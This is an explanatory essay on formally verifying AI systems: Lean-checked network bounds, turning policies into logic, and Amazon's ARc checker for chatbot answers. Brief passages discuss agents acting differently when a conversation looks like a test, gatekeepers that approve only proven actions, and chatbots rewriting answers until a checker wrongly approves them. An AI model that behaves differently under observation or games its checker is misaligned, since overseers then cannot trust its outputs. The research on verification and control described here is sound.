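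Lean proofs cover part of TorchLean. The main one for verification, on interval bounds, shows that if an individual operation's inputs lie in the given ranges, its output lies in the computed range. Working through the graph one operation at a time extends this guarantee to the whole network. Other proofs show that TorchLean computes derivatives correctly for the operations it supports, and that its model of 32-bit arithmetic matches exact arithmetic followed by rounding, as long as no number becomes too large to represent.

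For tighter bounds, TorchLean relies on certificates. Tools such as α,β-CROWN search for the best lines and the most useful splits, and George and colleagues have not yet rebuilt that whole search in Lean. An outside tool can do the search and hand over its results, and Lean then checks each step. The theorem they aim for has this form, where G is the graph, Φ the property, C the certificate and ⟦G⟧ the function that the graph computes:

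`checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⇒ Φ(⟦G⟧)`

This resembles the theorem for the refund checker, but the implication holds in only one direction, so a rejected certificate doesn't mean that the property is false. In the small example above, the certificate would contain the two lines with slope 0.5. The checker would confirm that each line lies above its ReLU and add up the results. For a large network, this kind of check takes much less work than finding good lines.

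TorchLean's proofs don't cover the graphics processors (GPUs) it can use for speed. It declares GPU routines with `opaque`, like `Misleads` in the first section, so Lean can't check what they compute. George and colleagues assume that each routine matches its specification, which developers can test but have not proved. The two can differ because a GPU may add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Commercial language models run on GPUs, so a theorem about such a model would
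 depend on this assumption to apply to the service that customers use.

The results so far are small. On 30 queries about a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Lean's interval method proved none and its linear relaxations proved 6. An outside tool reported 13, but those count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked the certificates. The Lean runs also used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose operations Lean's kernel can't check, so the 6 proofs depend on the computer's arithmetic as well as on the theorems. TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic avoids that dependence but is slow. In one step of an experiment on a neural controller, ordinary Python code took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds.

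### From plain language to a query, and from a query to text

Before a verifier can run, someone has to turn the requirement into a box and a set of inequalities. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for requirements such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed set of pixels expresses this requirement, because the beak is in a different place in each photo. A language model first extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude"). An image-recognition model then finds the beak in the photo, the user can approve or reject the location, and a short program writes a query in which only those pixels may change. An ordinary verifier then checks the query.

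The language model identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the data and the instructions. Locating the object was harder, and the best single configuration succeeded in 55% of the bird photos. At least one configuration succeeded in 83%, but a user would need to know which one was right. If the system marks the wing instead of the beak, the verifier may return a valid proof about the wing, so the user's approval matters.

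Elboher and colleagues tested classifiers of photos and loan applicants, which output a few scores. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) analyzes generated text instead. Its tool, LLMChecker, starts from a fixed opening such as "The player won because" and builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a cap, and it groups all the others into a dead end. A scoring program gives every text in the tree a number, for instance by counting male and female words. A model checker, a program that explores all the states of a system, then computes the exact probability that the score ever meets a condition, which the user writes in a logic called PCTL.

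For the opening about the player, Gross and colleagues set the threshold to 80%, the cap to 15 tokens and the length to five. With Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, the tree had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability that the text leaned male was 3.65%, and the probability that it leaned female was 0.30%. In a test for copied text, they gave two models the first words of Nabokov's *Lolita*. The probability that the next five tokens closely matched the novel was 33% for the larger model and 6% for the smaller.

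These probabilities are exact only for the tree. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep about a third of it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the true chance of a male-leaning text could be far above 3.65%. Even at a threshold of 90%, a tree for a 50-token message could omit more than 99% of the probability (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The shop would also need a separate tree for every conversation. Running the scoring program on the one message that the agent actually wrote would take much less computation and leave nothing out. The tree is more useful for estimating how often a model would write something bad if it answered the same prompt many times.

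LLMChecker is also limited by its scoring program. Counting gendered words is a decidable proxy for bias, so the exact probability it computes is that of a certain word count rather than of biased output.

### Why scale is only part of the problem

Researchers are trying to scale verification to larger models. For example, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes methods for splitting large models across many GPUs and applies them to verification. But even if a tool could settle any standard query about any language model in a second, the shop would still struggle to find a query worth running.

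The competition's benchmark for text shows the difficulty with inputs. Its small networks classify sentences sent to a chatbot, for example to recognize when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. The designers took a sentence, produced variants meant to keep its meaning, and converted each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers that represents the whole sentence. They then computed the smallest box containing these embeddings. The query is whether the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

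A box of this kind is a region of numbers that corresponds only loosely to meaning. Most points in it aren't the embedding of any sentence, so when α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 statements, the counterexamples it found may have been inputs that no user could type. A paraphrase that the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box, in which case the proof doesn't cover it. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. "You will get the refund on your card" and "You won't get the refund on your card" differ by one short word, and whether their embeddings are far enough apart depends on the model that produces them, which is not part of the network under verification. That network has only about 4,000 parameters.

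Images cause less trouble for verification than text does, because changing each pixel of a photo by up to 1/255 leaves it looking the same to a person. No comparably small change to text reliably preserves its meaning.

The other difficulty is specifying outputs. At each step, a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A linear inequality over these scores can require that "gift" scores higher than "credit" as the next word, which might be useful in the tablet case, but it can't require the message to be honest, because honesty depends on facts outside the text and has no agreed definition.

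One way around this is to attach a second network that scores the first network's output. In one competition benchmark, the first network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. For each query, a verifier must determine whether the estimate is always close to the request. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. The shop could in principle use a model as the judge and try to prove that it approves every message the agent can write. The theorem would be only about the judge's approval, so it could hold even if the agent can write misleading messages that the judge overlooks.

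With better queries, proofs about a network could still confirm properties that no runtime checker can. For example, a proof could confirm that an agent decides the same way whether or not a conversation looks like a test, for all the pairs of conversations in a region. The competition already includes requirements that compare two runs, such as that a network estimating the size of a database query's result must give a larger output for a larger input. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 statements in the benchmark that contains these requirements. The version of the query language that the competition introduced in 2026 also lets users write such comparisons directly.

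Proofs about networks can also extend beyond small regions. In *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) used Lean 4 to prove that a Hopfield network, a type from 1982 that stores patterns and recalls them from partial input, always settles into a stable state. Their proof covers every starting state and every network of this type. It also revealed a condition that textbook statements omit, that no neuron can be left out of the updates forever. The proof can be this general because Hopfield networks have symmetric connections by definition, and convergence follows from that symmetry. The definition of a transformer doesn't guarantee honesty in the same way. If a language model is honest, its honesty comes from the particular values of billions of parameters, and nobody has a short mathematical description of what those values do.

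### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers think the requirement should be about the world instead of the network's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes building three things for each high-stakes system: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a bound on the chance of harm. The paper's main argument is that testing can't provide enough assurance for a system that could do great damage, because the tests may miss the situation in which the damage occurs.

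Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. He argues that no one is close to having an accurate enough model for the threats that people worry about most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on the human body in detail. It would also require accurate data on the starting conditions, which may be just as hard to get.

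Supporters of the proposal can answer that the model can be deliberately cautious rather than a perfect simulation. It can allow for more outcomes than can really occur, so that a proof holds as long as reality stays within the model's limits. This is the same idea as the straight line above the ReLU, and it has the same drawback, because almost nothing can be proved with a model that allows too many outcomes.

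In the retail agent example, each side seems right about different cases. For refunds, only the order database and payment system matter, and a few lines of Lean can describe their relevant properties. For messages, the model would have to predict what customers will conclude from them. Dickson's objection applies fully there, even though a misleading refund message is far less serious than a dangerous virus.

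The best-known attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. In its original plan, capable AI systems would help experts write a model and a specification for one domain, such as an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would then allow only actions that came with a proof. The plan didn't depend on proving a large AI model safe by analysing its internals.

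Researchers have made more measurable progress on the verifier than on the other two components. The competition's tools settle thousands of queries, and TorchLean shows how Lean can check some of their answers. None of this work provides a model of the world or a specification for open-ended conversation, and none of it proves that a commercial language model is safe. The gatekeeper doesn't need that proof, because it can treat the language model as a black box and require a proof about each proposed action, provided that somebody has formally specified the rules for those actions.

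## Can a written policy be made formal without changing its meaning?

The shop's rules are in English, so somebody has to translate them into logic before a gatekeeper can enforce them. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. The result may be a few test cases, assertions that run with the program, or a full logical specification. Lahiri distinguishes this from autoformalization, which translates a text that is already complete, because users' requests usually leave things out. Company policies also leave things out, though they are longer and more careful than most requests.

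Researchers increasingly use language models to translate written policies into formal ones, as in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026). But existing systems typically accept the model's translation without validating it, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). A translation mistake is easy to overlook because Lean can still prove that the checker matches the specification, even though the checker then enforces the wrong rule.

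### Two readings of one sentence

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for controlling financial agents with Lean, includes the rule "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." The limit could apply to each trade separately or to the day's total.

```lean
structure Day where
  capital : Nat          -- available capital, in dollars
  executed : List Nat    -- trades already executed today

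def PerTrade (d : Day) (t : Nat) : Prop :=
  10 * t ≤ d.capital

def DailyTotal (d : Day) (t : Nat) : Prop :=
  10 * (d.executed.sum + t) ≤ d.capital
```

Both definitions type-check. Suppose the firm has $1,000,000 available and its agent requests three trades of $60,000 each. `PerTrade` allows all three, for a total of $180,000, because each is below $100,000. `DailyTotal` allows the first but not the second, which would bring the total to $120,000.

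Type-checking catches malformed rules, such as one that compares a trade's value with a list of trades, but it doesn't catch well-formed rules that misstate the policy. If the rule's author swaps the two sides of the inequality in `PerTrade`, Lean accepts a rule that allows only trades of at least 10% of capital.

The word "available" is also ambiguous. The firm could measure its capital once in the morning or subtract each trade as it happens. In the second case, a trade of $60,000 lowers the limit on the next trade from $100,000 to $94,000. Neither definition specifies which method to use, so the programmer who fills in the `capital` field will decide, perhaps without noticing. The shop's first refund rule had a similar gap, since it didn't account for earlier refunds.

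### Why no program can settle the question

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, explains that we can check mechanically whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification matches what the user intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a natural criterion for a correct translation: the text and the formal policy P should agree on every action in every state the system can reach.

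`for every state s and action a:  the text allows a in s  ⇔  P(s, a)`

A program can often compute the right-hand side, but the left-hand side has no formal definition. Writing one would only produce a second formal policy, and we could ask the same question about it. This obstacle is different from Rice's theorem. If both sides were formal policies, comparing them would be a well-defined problem, and a solver could do it immediately for rules as simple as the two above.

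Sometimes the person who wrote a policy had no definite intention for the formal version to match. The trading rule's writer may never have thought about several trades on one day. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of the 2 or drop both, and only the user can say which is right.

Proving that a program meets a specification doesn't show that the specification matches the English description. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of English descriptions and specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification.

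A successful proof can even be a sign that the specification is wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an English requirement and an incorrect C program, without saying that the program was wrong. The program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because it doesn't meet the requirement. Across 903 incorrect programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that the faulty program satisfied. Wang and colleagues' automated analysis classed six as too weak to expose the bug and 27 as descriptions of the bug itself. A firm that shows a model its existing trading software while asking it to formalize the policy runs the same risk.

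### How often models get it right

Published success rates for language models writing formal specifications range from below 10% to above 80%. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could describe planning problems in PDDL, the standard language for automated planners. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested them on TLA+, which engineers at Amazon and Microsoft use to describe distributed systems. Three other papers tested specifications of small programs: *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) in Rocq; *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) in Verus, a verifier for Rust; and *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in Lean.

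| Study | Model and method | What counted as correct | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o, without worked examples | Equivalent to a reference problem | 24.8% |
| Bisharat and colleagues | 25 open-weight models, best of four prompting methods | Passes a model checker | 8.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Provably accepts all the good test cases, and no proof that it accepts a bad one | 28.0% |
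| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, shown an incorrect program | Fails verification and rejects more than 40% of the program's wrong outputs in tests | 26.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as an agent with tools | Right verdict on every hidden test | 77.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 25 rounds of repair | Passes the hidden tests of VERINA, a Lean benchmark | 86.6% |

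These numbers can't be ranked, and the lower ones are especially easy to misread. The PDDL result is for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but its errors are still instructive. Of the problems it wrote, 94.4% were solvable, so a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem about 70% of the time. In the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for PDDL translations on one benchmark and conclude that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. But they also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

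The TLA+ figure is an average over 650 runs, of which 56 passed. One model with eight billion parameters passed 14 of its 26 tasks, while many others passed none. The other three prompting methods scored zero with these models, mostly because of faults in the test setup, such as files that the model checker couldn't find. Bisharat and colleagues tested GPT-5 with only one of those methods, and it passed 7 of 26. The measure is also indirect, because a model checker compares a specification with the properties listed in a configuration file, not with the English description.

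Yang and colleagues' figure depends heavily on how well models write proofs, because a specification counted as accepting a test case only if a model could prove in Rocq that it did. When they applied this test to specifications that human experts had written for the same 164 problems, the best model completed the proofs for only 50, or 30.5%. A score of 28.0% is therefore close to what the experts' specifications would have received. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect with correct programs. GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification 36.6% of the time when the model was given only the code, but 25.2% when it was also given the requirement. In one case, the requirement defined the size of a shape step by step and the code used a direct formula. The model followed the requirement, and the verifier could not prove that the step-by-step definition matched the formula.

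The highest figure comes from the most elaborate method, Ye and colleagues' VeriSpecGen. A model breaks the description into separate requirements, writes tests for each one, and records which requirement each test belongs to. Lean then tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test, and a model judges the tests Lean can't decide. If a test fails, the model repairs only the clause for that requirement. Once every test passes, the model looks for new cases that might break the specification.

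Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0% without any of this. Letting it review and revise its own work raised the score to 72.2%, and the full method added another 14.4 points. Self-review lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 29.3% to 27.0%, but the full method raised it to 50.3%.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. On Agarwal and colleagues' 581 tasks, the other leading models scored between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems they could solve in code.

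None of the six studies translated a company's policy. Most used programming problems or puzzles, which have exact answers and don't depend on what a firm means by "available", so the shop can't use the table to estimate its own chances of an accurate translation.

### Ways to test a specification

The most direct test is to check the formal rule against cases with known answers, including some it should allow and some it should forbid. A single trade of $150,000 breaks the trading rule under both readings, so it can't show which reading was formalized. A second trade of $60,000 can, because only one reading forbids it.

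A specification can be too strict and refuse something it should allow, or too loose and allow something it should refuse. (Lahiri calls a specification without these faults sound and complete, respectively, the reverse of how the first section used the words for checkers.) To find loose specifications, Lahiri's 2024 method alters a correct output and checks whether the specification now rejects it. Human reviewers had given their top grade, "strong", to a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4 and 5. The specification rejected an answer of 6 but accepted 4 alone, because it didn't require the result to contain all the shared elements.

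A program can help find useful cases. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, has a model write several candidate programs and tests. It then finds inputs on which the candidates disagree and asks the user which behavior is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. For the trading rule, a similar tool would ask whether the second trade may go ahead, a question a compliance officer can answer without reading Lean.

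Test cases miss errors that their writers didn't anticipate. Agarwal and colleagues included inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs, and these exposed faulty specifications that had passed the official tests. A model judge did worse than testing, missing 26% of the failures that the tests caught. A test's expected answer can also be wrong. VeriSpecGen took its expected answers from a program that a model had written, so if the model misunderstood the problem, the tests could accept a specification with the same mistake.

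Proofs cover every case at once. The author writes down something that should follow from the rule and tries to prove it. For example, the daily limit should also rule out any single trade above 10%:

```lean
theorem daily_limits_each (d : Day) (t : Nat) :
    DailyTotal d t → PerTrade d t := by
  intro h
  unfold DailyTotal at h
  unfold PerTrade
  omega
```

The theorem holds for every day and every trade, but it doesn't help the firm choose between the two readings, since both rule out large single trades. It would be more useful to try proving that the day's total never exceeds 10% after an approved trade. This follows from `DailyTotal`, but the three trades of $60,000 are a counterexample under `PerTrade`. Proving that the policy allows at least one trade is also useful, because a contradictory set of rules forbids everything and so satisfies any requirement about what must never happen.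 Tools can search for such contradictions and for counterexamples automatically. But finding many of the defects in published Lean benchmarks requires an understanding of meaning that these tools lack, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026).

Another approach is to translate the specification back into English. In claimcheck, one model describes the specification without seeing the requirement, and a second model judges whether the two English texts give the same guarantee. Amster and colleagues hide the requirement because a model that has read it tends to repeat it. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list. The description said the result contains "all elements except the last one", which made the error obvious.

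Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs. In a third of them, a correct specification had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful pairs it accepted and the share of faulty pairs it rejected. On the Lean pairs, the back-translation method scored 87.9%, compared with 79.7% for a single model shown both texts. It still missed about 12% of the faulty pairs. The advantage shrinks with stronger models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94.6% in a single step and 95.2% with back-translation added.

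Back-translation is especially weak on ambiguous rules, because the English translation can reintroduce the ambiguity. A model might describe `PerTrade` as "trades may not exceed 10% of available daily capital". This matches the original sentence almost word for word, and a compliance officer who has the daily total in mind would approve it.

Comparing two formal translations avoids this, because a solver can determine whether they are equivalent. If one model produces `PerTrade` and another produces `DailyTotal`, the solver can return a day on which the translations give different results, and the firm can decide what should happen on that day. The comparison won't reveal an error if both models produce the same wrong translation, which may well happen when they are trained on similar text.

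Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a roundtrip check on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, which are much closer to a company policy than programming puzzles are. A model formalized each rule, translated the formula back into English, and formalized the translation. A solver then compared the two formulas, using a fixed vocabulary for each area of law. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning among rules that failed the solver's check as among those that passed. A failure doesn't always mean that the first formula is wrong, since the error may come from a later step. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore have a model find the first faulty step and repair only that one. They also warn that the two formulas can agree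 and still misrepresent the law.

Expert review is the only one of these methods that can draw on what the policy's authors meant but didn't write down. But experts make mistakes. Besides the specification for shared elements, Lahiri found at least two others that were too loose, though reviewers had graded them as strong. He also found a few test cases with copying errors, such as 25 for the cube of 5. Even the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, had to revise its specification many times before it matched the behavior they intended.

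Whoever writes the Lean may not know the policy, and the people who know it best often can't read Lean. Some systems, such as Amazon's ARc, therefore have people vet the formal policy before it goes into use. A compliance officer can contribute most by ruling on the specific cases that the other methods turn up. Once the officer has decided about the second trade, the firm can also correct the English policy, for example to "The total value of trades executed in a day must not exceed 10% of the capital available that morning."

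## How well can free-text answers be checked against a formal policy?

A firm with an accurate formal policy still can't check its chatbot's answers directly, because the chatbot writes in English. A program can compare an answer with the policy only after the answer has also been translated into logic, and a compliance officer doesn't have time to review that translation while the customer waits.

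Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, that tries to check a chatbot's statements about a written policy, such as a claim that a passenger can get a refund. It is part of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for running AI models. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) explain how ARc works and test it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Instead of Lean, ARc uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once.

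### From an answer to a verdict

ARc first turns the policy document into a policy model, which consists of variables, an English description of each variable, and rules that relate them. A language model translates the document piece by piece, and the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. For example, if a park charges 75% of its regular fee in the low season, the rule is

```
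(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

where `=>` means "if … then". People can then vet the rules, which ARc also displays in English produced from fixed templates. This work happens once per policy, but it can be substantial. One document of 274 pages produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

The remaining steps run each time the chatbot answers. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise `totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50` and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`.

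ARc then gives each pair an agreement score, the share of the translations that support it. A translation T supports a pair if

`T ⊨ (P ⇒ C)   and not   T ⊨ ¬P`

where ⊨ means "logically implies". The solver tests this, so the models don't have to use the same formula. "Older than 65" and "at least 66" count as the same claim if ages are whole numbers. The second condition is there because a false premise implies everything, so a translation that contradicted P would otherwise support any conclusion drawn from it. If two models translate the answer as "you can enter" and one as "you can't", the first pair scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so ARc would report the translation as ambiguous.

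If a pair reaches the threshold, the solver compares it with the policy model M. The table lists the possible verdicts, with the responses that AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends.

| Verdict | When ARc returns it | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | Send the answer |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | M and P allow C to be true or false | Add the missing condition, or ask the customer |
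| Impossible | M implies that P is false | Look for a contradiction in the conversation or the policy |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | Ask the customer, or describe the variables better |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | Shorten the text or simplify the policy |
| NoTranslations | The policy has no variables for what the text states | Add variables, or filter out the topic |

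### Can a senior visit the park for $35.40?

Bayless and colleagues give an example in which a park's regular admission fee is $50. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their admission with credits, which are sold in batches of five at $0.60 each and count as $1 each. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no.

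| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Credits raise the fee but lower the cost, so the senior can get in with six cents left over. ARc returned Satisfiable, with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which the visitor doesn't. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the chatbot's answer correct after ruling out credits because of the lower discount.

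The correct answer, "Yes, you can visit", would also get the verdict Satisfiable, because it doesn't mention the credits the visitor must buy to get in. To be Valid, it would have to explain how to pay.

The example also depends on one reading of the policy. ARc's policy model applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 fee instead, the visit would cost $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot would have been right to say no.

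### What the soundness score hides

Bayless and colleagues built their main test set, ConditionalQA-logic, from questions and answers about short policy documents. Many of the answers are correct only under certain conditions. The team kept 349 valid answers and assembled 173 that were not valid, mostly by removing a condition or reversing a claim. Nobody vetted the policy models for this test. The published counts add up to 1,566 decisions, or three for each answer.

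At the strictest setting, where all three translations must agree, ARc had a soundness score of 99.2%, meaning that 0.8% of all its decisions were false approvals. Soundness in the logical sense, by contrast, permits no false approvals. ARc approved 2.5% of the not-valid answers (the false-positive rate) and 15.6% of the valid ones (recall).

ARc approved 176 answers, of which 13 (7.4%) were invalid, and it failed to approve 884 of the 1,047 valid answers. The soundness score looks much better because its denominator includes all the answers that ARc didn't approve. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, even if it was broken and returned an error every time. A checker that approved everything would also score 99% if it was checking a shop's agent that was right 99% of the time.

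An operator deciding how far to trust an approval also needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong. With the rates from this test, about 14% of approvals would be wrong if the chatbot were right half the time, but less than 2% if it were right 90% of the time.

An, Bayless and colleagues published a new version of the paper under the same title in 2026, with 563 answers and newer models. The table compares the two tests. The three-model judge approves an answer only if all three models approve it. LINC is an academic system that also translates text into logic.

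| Test | Checker | Soundness score | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ARc, three translations | 99.2% | 15.6% | 13 of 176 (7.4%) |
| 2025 | ARc, one translation | 98.6% | 31.7% | 22 of 354 (6.2%) |
| 2025 | Three-model judge | 98.3% | 29.0% | 26 of 330 (7.9%) |
| 2026 | ARc, three translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| 2026 | ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
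| 2026 | Three-model judge | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
| 2026 | LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |

In the 2025 test, ARc made half as many false approvals as the three-model judge, but it also approved about half as many valid answers, so their approvals were about equally reliable. Requiring three translations to agree didn't make ARc's approvals more reliable, because it removed a larger share of the valid approvals than of the false ones. ARc did better on both comparisons in 2026. But the differences amount to only a few cases, and because each answer went through the checker three times, the ten false approvals could come from as few as four answers.

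LINC has the best soundness score, partly because it failed to produce any verdict in 696 of its 1,689 attempts.

Another result from the 2025 paper suggests that some of ARc's performance may come from restating the policy as explicit rules rather than from the solver. When the three-model judge read ARc's extracted rules instead of the policy document, its soundness score rose to 98.9%, and 6.5% of its approvals were wrong. Its recall was 24.7%, still well above ARc's.

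### Amazon's case for low recall

An and colleagues defend both the score and the low recall. ARc's customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and they told Amazon that they care most about how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. The soundness score measures that likelihood for the mix of answers in the test. A chatbot that wrongly tells people they qualify for a 0% loan harms many people, while an answer that ARc doesn't approve can go back to the chatbot for rewriting or on to a member of staff.

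This makes sense for a bank with enough staff, but at 14.9% recall, the bank would hold back about 85% of answers even from a chatbot that never made a mistake.

ARc returns the rules or scenarios behind its verdict, and a language model uses them to revise the answer. On human-vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, which often only needed a missing condition added. But ARc itself assigned the Valid verdicts, so the increase doesn't show how many of those answers were correct.

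Each rewrite also gives the checker another chance to approve a wrong answer. The test set contains 14 questions that the policy documents can't answer, so a checker should reject every answer to them. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, a single model judge had approved answers to all 14, the three-model judge had approved nine, and ARc had approved one. The sample is small, but it is better evidence for ARc than the soundness score, because a chatbot that keeps rewriting until an answer passes will tend to produce one that its checker wrongly approves.

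### An airline's refund policy

Bayless and colleagues also tested ARc on Ryanair's refund policy, with and without human vetting. The test had 62 items, of which 44 were valid.

| | Valid answers approved | Not-valid answers approved | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 25.0% |
| After vetting | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 45.5% |

Vetting exposed an error in how ARc had formalized the refund rules. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions much later. ARc had formalized the general rule and the exception for denied boarding as two independent rules, so when both applied to a passenger, one granted the refund and the other refused it. ARc therefore returned Impossible for a correct answer, but it also returned the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers could see what to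 fix.

Other problems needed a decision from the airline. The policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

Vetting took several hours and clearly improved recall. The evidence that it reduced false approvals is weaker. ARc approved none of the 18 wrong answers, but a system that approves 15% of wrong answers would do the same about one time in twenty, so the true rate could still be that high. The reviewers had also run some of the test items while correcting the policy, and only about a third of the items were new to the system.

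### What a Valid verdict leaves out

The solver is reliable, and AWS's documentation tells users to look for mistakes in the translation first. If all three models misread a sentence in the same way, the agreement score is 1.0 and the solver gives a correct verdict on the wrong claim. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of such a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because people will examine it less critically than they would a bare prediction.

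A Valid verdict also covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts doctor's notes and has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc may return Valid. ARc will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so the operator has to read that list as well as the verdict.

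ARc also takes its premises from the conversation. Suppose Chen Silva, who paid for the tablets with a gift card, tells the shop's agent, "I paid with my Mastercard." If the agent promises a refund to the Mastercard, the promise follows from the policy and what Silva wrote, so ARc can approve it. To catch the error, the shop would have to supply the payment method from its own records and make sure those records override what the customer says.

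The shop's rule against misleading messages is a poor fit for ARc, whose variables can be true-or-false values, numbers or choices from a fixed list. The shop could declare a true-or-false variable called `messageIsMisleading`, but the translating models would then have to decide its value, which would make them model judges. AWS advises against policies that depend on free-form text or that require the translation step to interpret a value. ARc accepts free text as input but works best when the policy needs only a few definite facts from that text.

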